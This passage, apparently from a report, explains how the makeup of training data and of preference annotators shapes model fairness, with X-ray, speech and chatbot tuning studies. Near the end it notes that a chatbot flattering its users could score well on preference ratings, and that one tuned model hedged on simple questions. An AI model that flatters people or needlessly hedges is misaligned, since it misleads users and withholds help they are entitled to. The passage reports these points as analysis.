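If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no allocation can change either group's accuracy by more than four points. If ε is 0.3, the limit is 60 points, which rules out very little. So the theorem can show that a group's share of the training data won't matter much. It can't show that a larger share helps, so the evidence that well-separated groups benefit from more of their own data comes from the experiments.

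The proof also assumes a yes-or-no task and a representation that stays fixed during fine-tuning, whereas developers often adjust the whole network. The inequality is guaranteed only for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, or when the illness is equally common in both groups. In the X-ray data, 28% of patients over 60 had fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of younger ones. A model that predicts fluid more often could become more accurate on older patients and less accurate on younger ones with no change in ε or overall accuracy. The experiments used balanced accuracy, so this problem doesn't affect the slopes in the table.

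### Testing before paying

A developer can use the same idea before commissioning a large collection. It runs a small labelled sample from each group through the pretrained model it plans to fine-tune, records the inputs to the last layer, and measures how far apart the groups are among examples with the same correct answer. Small samples make groups look further apart than they are, so the developer should compare the result with random splits of the same size. An attribute is worth paying to balance if its groups are clearly further apart than the random splits.

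Alloula and colleagues tried this on two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Groups that differed in how the image was taken were furthest apart, followed by groups based on age, ethnicity and gender. As the team predicted, balancing the type of scanner and the viewing angle helped most, raising average group accuracy by two or three points. Balancing gender or race had little effect.

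The test can't be run on a group from which the developer has no data. The experiments covered only yes-or-no classification, not speech recognition or chatbots, and the groups were broad. A model that is insensitive to the split between white and non-white patients could still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among the non-white patients. The researchers worry that companies might use a result like this as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised groups.

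### X-rays of women that didn't help women

A 2020 chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues had already cast doubt on balancing. It found that the share of women in the training data strongly affected the performance gap between the sexes, but that the model did badly on some groups even when trained on that group alone. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tried to find out why in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023).

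The researchers used two public collections of chest X-rays, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one called CheXpert, with about 95,000 patients between them. They trained models on sets with no women, half women and only women, then tested each model on equal numbers of men and women. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the NIH models always did better on men, even when every training image was of a woman. The CheXpert models showed the opposite pattern, with better results on women.

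The theory that breast tissue obscures the lungs and makes women's X-rays harder to read doesn't easily explain why women did better in one collection and worse in the other. The gaps also remained when the researchers cropped off the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts. The researchers then trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. So at least part of the problem was in the test images and labels, and new training data would not have removed that part.

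### When a representative sample widens the gap

Borza and colleagues expected that more representative data would give fairer models, meaning ones with a smaller gap between groups. Across six datasets, they found that it rarely did. Their explanation is that some groups are harder to learn from. In a simplified model with a single input, they show that the expected gap between two groups' errors is proportional to

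σ_B / √n_B − σ_A / √n_A

where n is the number of examples from a group and σ measures how noisy its labels are. The gap disappears only when n_B / n_A equals σ_B² / σ_A².

In the two-language country, suppose the labels for language B are twice as noisy as those for A. To close the gap, the developer needs four times as many examples of B as of A. Language B, spoken by 10% of the population, would then make up 80% of the dataset. With a proportional sample of 900 hours of A and 100 of B, the term for B is six times as large as the term for A. If B were ten times as noisy, it would need a hundred times as many examples as A, which few developers could afford.

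Similar limits appeared with real data. Borza and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would recover, using training sets of 2,000 records. When they drew patients individually, increasing a group's share of the training set never worsened results for that group, but often improved them only slightly. They could find a mix that gave both groups equal results only when they split patients by age. When they split patients by ethnicity or gender, the same group had better results whatever the mix.

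The results also depended on how they selected patients. When they raised a group's share of the data by choosing which hospitals to sample, exceeding the group's true share of patients made predictions worse for every group, including the one they were trying to help. Hospitals that treat many patients from one group probably differ in other ways, such as how ill their patients are. A developer that recruits all its speakers of B in one town could have the same problem.

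The gap between two groups can widen even as results improve for both, so a wider gap doesn't mean that representative data harmed anyone. But a developer who has promised equal performance shouldn't expect a representative sample to produce it.

### Speech that the model has rarely heard

Speech disabilities are a different case, because the recordings contain sounds missing from other people's speech. Parkinson's disease, for example, can make speech quiet, hoarse or slurred. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from Americans with conditions that affect their speech. Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues describe its first results in *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (2024). They started with a recogniser that got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers, and tested it on 42 people with Parkinson's.

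| Recogniser | Word error rate for speakers with Parkinson's |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.3% |
| After fine-tuning on the project's recordings | 23.7% |

The recordings released for training and development came from 211 other people with the disease. Using them cut errors by about a third, but the recogniser still made about seven times as many mistakes as it had for typical speakers. Later systems have done much better. In a 2025 competition that used more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with a range of speech disabilities, the winning team's system got 8.1% of words wrong. The two results come from different test speakers and different models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more data.

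*Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024) describes how Google researchers added about 1,000 hours of disordered speech when fine-tuning a large speech recogniser. This was less than 1% of the system's training data. Errors on disordered speech fell by 33% when people read prompts and by 26% when they talked freely, with no significant loss on standard tests. Models personalised to one speaker were still better, which suggests that people with speech disabilities also differ a great deal from one another in how they speak.

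Results can improve in the same way for a language that a speech recogniser has had little training data in, as they did for Kinyarwanda with the first 50 hours of recordings. For both kinds of speaker, the model lacked something basic that it could learn only from their recordings.

### Problems that more data won't solve

Even a well-allocated dataset can produce a poor model if its labels are bad. More data helps when transcribers make random errors, because these partly cancel out, but the model will learn any error they make consistently. Software extracted the chest X-ray labels from doctors' written reports, and Weng and colleagues note that a common program can label "no change from previous" as no disease. Suppose such a program misses an illness in 20% of sick women and 5% of sick men. A model trained on a million of these X-rays, half from women, would still learn to miss the illness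 more often in women, and a test set labeled the same way would count those misses as correct. Paying experts to relabel a few hundred images would help more than buying thousands of new ones.

The score can also measure the wrong thing. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that a model scored 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. The model is therefore partly recognising the treatment, which doesn't help patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. More X-rays from the same hospitals would contain more drains and teach the same shortcut. The developer needs images from before treatment and a test set without drains.

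Drains might also explain some of the gap between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in the NIH collection, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. Earlier work on that collection found scores of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. If a group's overall score is roughly the average of these two, weighted by the share of its patients with drains, the difference in drain rates would put men ahead by only about 0.01. Drains are therefore probably a small part of the gap, though they are a serious flaw in the measure.

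Some groups are harder to predict with a given model or kind of input. Borza and colleagues found this when using American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Changing the shares of men and women in the training data made little difference unless one sex was almost absent. A more complex model required only some extra computing. It narrowed the gap between the sexes in how often high earners were correctly identified, and up to a point it also improved overall accuracy. For very slurred speech, a better microphone or video of the speaker's lips might help more than another hour of audio.

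A developer can often tell these problems from a shortage of data by training on a quarter, a half and all of its examples from the group. If the group's error is still falling when the model trains on all of them, more examples will probably help. If the error has levelled off but is still high, the developer should have experts recheck the group's labels, then try a different model or a different kind of input, before paying for more recordings.

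## Choosing the people whose preferences train a chatbot

Two careful doctors should usually agree on whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, because it either does or it doesn't. But two people can compare the same chatbot answers, prefer different ones, and both be right about what they like. The people a developer hires to judge answers therefore influence how the chatbot treats everyone else.

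### How preferences tune a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Next, the model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked them, and OpenAI trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the model answered 31,000 requests, the reward model rather than people scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

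The reward model gives each answer a score, r. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers commonly link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, the short answer's score should be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With or without a reward model, the chatbot learns from the people who made the comparisons.

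A small pool of annotators can stand in for millions of users because training applies their judgements to answers that nobody has rated. This works well when nearly everyone would agree, for example that an answer should address the question, but when people disagree, every user gets answers that fit the pool's tastes.

Tuning can also make a chatbot give an answer almost every time when only a slim majority of annotators prefer it. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from its starting behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, tuning multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). Suppose annotators prefer the short answer 60% of the time, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give the short answer or the long one. With β at 1, it would end up giving the short answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.05,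 which Zhang and colleagues used in most of their DPO experiments, it would give the short answer 99.97% of the time. Real training usually stops before reaching this solution, but it moves the chatbot in the same direction.

### Who the annotators have been

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its 2022 project, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so the data couldn't show which answers divided people. In a preliminary test by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors who hadn't supplied any training data preferred the tuned model to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that similar workers shared the pool's preferences, but it is weak evidence about the public.

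Anthropic's first large preference dataset was even more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in total, so on average each of those 20 contributed about 19 times as much as each of the others.

Bigger pools weren't necessarily more representative. OpenAssistant had thousands of volunteers, but they were overwhelmingly male. Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, lets anyone compare answers from two anonymous models. Ziems and colleagues report that it covers 96 languages but that the vast majority of its data is in English.

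### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, made the first large, deliberate attempt to recruit a broad range of annotators. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. They sought at least 300 people each for the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For 33 other countries, they set quotas to get a similar number of participants from each region of the world. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

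The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model then continued the conversation.

People from different backgrounds asked about broadly similar things, but people who asked the same question preferred different answers. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be noise.

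Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of annotators matters. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample, let each group choose its best-rated model, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups of 100 men also tended to choose worse models for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100.

Groups of 100 white people did better than mixed groups by the same measure, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have preferred the all-white groups.

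No model satisfied everyone. When the most popular model was one of four on offer, American participants rated it highest only 45% of the time, though this was well above the 25% expected by chance.

### Meta's survey in five countries

Zhang and colleagues carried out two projects at Meta, a survey of 15,000 people and a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The dataset was made by a different and much smaller group than the one surveyed, but Ziems and colleagues mistakenly describe the survey's participants as the people who made it.

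For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them.

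The researchers focused on two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from international surveys. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. They also gave the requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell on each dimension.

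People's scores varied widely within every country, but the distributions looked similar across countries, so a developer who balanced annotators only by country would miss most of this variation. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression corner. The researchers concluded that the models matched only 41% of human preferences, based on the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions.

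The researchers left out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Those choices were the most direct evidence of whether people liked what a model normally says, so the 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers.

| Country | How often people chose the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
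| India | 35% |

If people had chosen at random, these figures would all be 25%. The researchers excluded the default answers because most expressed the same values as one of the other options and would have skewed the scores. But this means a typical American's score on each dimension is based on only about three choices, so some of the variety among people may be due to chance. People who chose at random among the remaining three answers would also score near the middle on average.

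### Representative annotators need varied answers

Zhang and colleagues' most useful finding is that the answers on offer limit which preferences people can reveal. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and would like its answer to mention their faith. If all four answers on offer are secular, their choice can't reveal that preference, even if the pool of annotators is perfectly representative.

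Developers usually generate the options by running a model several times with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. On average across the models, a set of four answers generated this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. The developer would then need about 23 answers for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

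The researchers reached 60% with only four answers by asking the model to write all four together and represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method also raised the share of sets with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this affected training, they produced three versions of the answers to PRISM's requests. Their GPT-4o judge then acted as an annotator who consistently preferred one kind of value. The table shows how often the judge preferred Llama 3.3 after fine-tuning and DPO over the original model, where 50% means no change.

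| Value the judge preferred | Separate answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Answers written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Even if every annotator had wanted traditional answers, ordinary sampling would barely have changed the model. Using 21 models helped little because they tended to give similar answers. Asking one model for varied answers costs almost nothing, so a developer should do that before paying for more annotators.

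The evidence for this remedy is narrower than the evidence for the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested only two dimensions of values, and people may disagree more about humour, bluntness or length. The judge was also imperfect, matching the researchers' labels on the survey's answers 80–84% of the time for traditional values and 88–91% for survival values, depending on the language. Its errors could have affected the 41% figure, but they matter less in the training experiment, which tested whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whether or not they were correct.

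### The Community Alignment dataset

For the dataset itself, a labelling vendor hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Most of the answers they compared came from negatively correlated sampling.

| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
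| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators in balanced subsets | none | 473 | 2,215 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which helps distinguish someone who dislikes an answer's values from someone who finds it too long.

The annotators were not a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues wanted them to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men and only 4% were known to be 55 or older. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Annotators also had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which probably excluded many people with less schooling. In the American sample, 77% had at least a degree or similar post-secondary qualification.

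A second round of recruitment targeted the missing groups. The researchers then selected subsets that came within 10 percentage points of their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance education as well, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

### Rebalancing a pool that already exists

A developer with an unbalanced pool of annotators can copy the judgements of underrepresented annotators instead of recruiting more. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They assign each group of annotators a weight, as in ordinary reweighting, then scale and round the weights to get the number of copies of each judgement.

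One test of PAIR used models that detect offensive tweets and a simulated population. Half the people were less likely than average to see a tweet as offensive, and half were more likely. A representative pool had six annotators of each type per tweet. The unbalanced pools had three of the more sensitive type and either six or nine of the less sensitive type. PAIR used the pool of nine annotators and counted the three more sensitive annotators' labels twice.

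Training on an unbalanced pool harmed the models' calibration but hardly changed their accuracy. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often something is true. For example, if 40% of the population finds a tweet offensive, a calibrated model gives it a probability of 40%. Eckman and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's probability and the share of the original annotators who called the tweet offensive. Their measure of accuracy, the F1 score, depends only on the yes-or-no answers.

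Suppose a population is split equally between less sensitive and more sensitive people, and 20% of the first group and 60% of the second find a tweet offensive, which is 40% overall. In a pool of nine less sensitive annotators and three more sensitive ones, only 30% will find it offensive on average. A model trained on this pool will give an estimate that is ten points too low, but it will still label the tweet "not offensive" because both figures are below 50%. The label changes only for tweets near 50%, so a developer who checks only the accuracy of the labels can miss the error caused by an unbalanced pool.

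With PAIR, calibration for offensive language was about as good as with the representative pool. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, PAIR helped only on tweets that divided the original annotators. In this simulation, the developer knew exactly which type each annotator was. In practice, a developer would have to use traits such as age, and copying one older woman's judgements doesn't show what other older women think. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 12 labels per tweet after copying are equivalent to only eight from a balanced pool.

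### Averaging or personalising

Rebalancing a pool can change which preference a chatbot follows, but a chatbot tuned to give everyone the same kind of answer will still disappoint people who prefer another kind. In the two-language country, speakers of A make up 90% of the population. Suppose 60% of them and 20% of B speakers prefer short answers, and everyone else prefers long ones.

| What the chatbot does | A speakers satisfied | B speakers satisfied | Everyone |
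|---|---|---|---|
| Gives short answers, the majority choice in a proportional pool | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Gives long answers, the majority choice in a pool with equal numbers of A and B speakers | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Gives short answers in A and long ones in B | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Follows each person's own preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adapting to the group helps B speakers a great deal but raises overall satisfaction by only six points, because most of the disagreement is within the groups. Real preferences can follow this pattern too. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, preferences varied widely within each country but looked similar across countries.

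A chatbot could do much better by adapting to individuals, but it has to learn what each person wants. Community Alignment is more useful than PRISM for studying this, because its typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For a preference as simple as response length, the chatbot could ask the user.

Current models seem to give much less varied advice than people do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and asked ten people to choose in each. They then tested 25 models, which they told to commit to one action. When people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average, so switching chatbots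 wouldn't give users much variety. Preference tuning could produce this pattern, but the study doesn't show that it did.

Chatbots should not necessarily copy the variety of human advice. A person who asks the same question twice may reasonably expect the same answer, and Taubenfeld and colleagues don't propose that models match the population. A model's departure from a strong consensus is more worrying, and some of the leading models departed from it in 15–20% of the dilemmas on which people largely agreed.

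### Whether people should get what they prefer

The case for matching users' preferences is strongest for matters of taste, because users know better than a developer whether they want a short answer or a formal tone. There is also good evidence that preference data make models more useful. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had tuned on such data to an untuned GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters.

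But people can prefer answers that are bad for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues point out that some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. When a request concerns a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from that group, which means departing from proportional representation.

A representative pool of annotators will share the public's mistakes. If 70% of people believe a medical myth, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward answers that repeat it. Instructions to annotators can also introduce faults. OpenAI's tuned model sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward humility.

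Most of these studies can't settle the disagreement, because they judge success by asking people which answer they prefer. A chatbot that flatters its users could do well on that measure. To find out whether people are better off, a developer would have to measure something else, such as whether they solved their problem or were still happy with their decision a month later.

### When expertise matters more

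For many requests, annotators' knowledge matters more than how well they represent the chatbot's users. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA didn't try to match any population. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge STEM answers, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers that weren't in English.

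At least three people judged each comparison. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the comparison if even those differed widely. This filtering makes sense for code, where someone who disagrees may have missed a bug. For a question about religion or family life, it could discard the disagreements that PRISM was built to record. The dataset's high agreement scores partly result from this filtering, so they don't show that users would agree.

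A program can check some answers without annotators, for example by verifying the result of a sum or running code against tests, and developers increasingly train models on these automatic checks. But developers still need people to judge whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. When an explanation is meant for beginners, beginners can judge its clarity better than experts can.

Many requests need more than one kind of judge. Suppose someone with diabetes asks a chatbot whether they can fast for Ramadan. Doctors should judge whether the advice is safe, and Muslims with diabetes should judge whether it is respectful and practical. If the developer asked a single pool to choose the better answer, a warm but dangerous answer could beat a safe one. The developer could instead have doctors reject unsafe answers, then ask Muslims with diabetes to choose among the rest.
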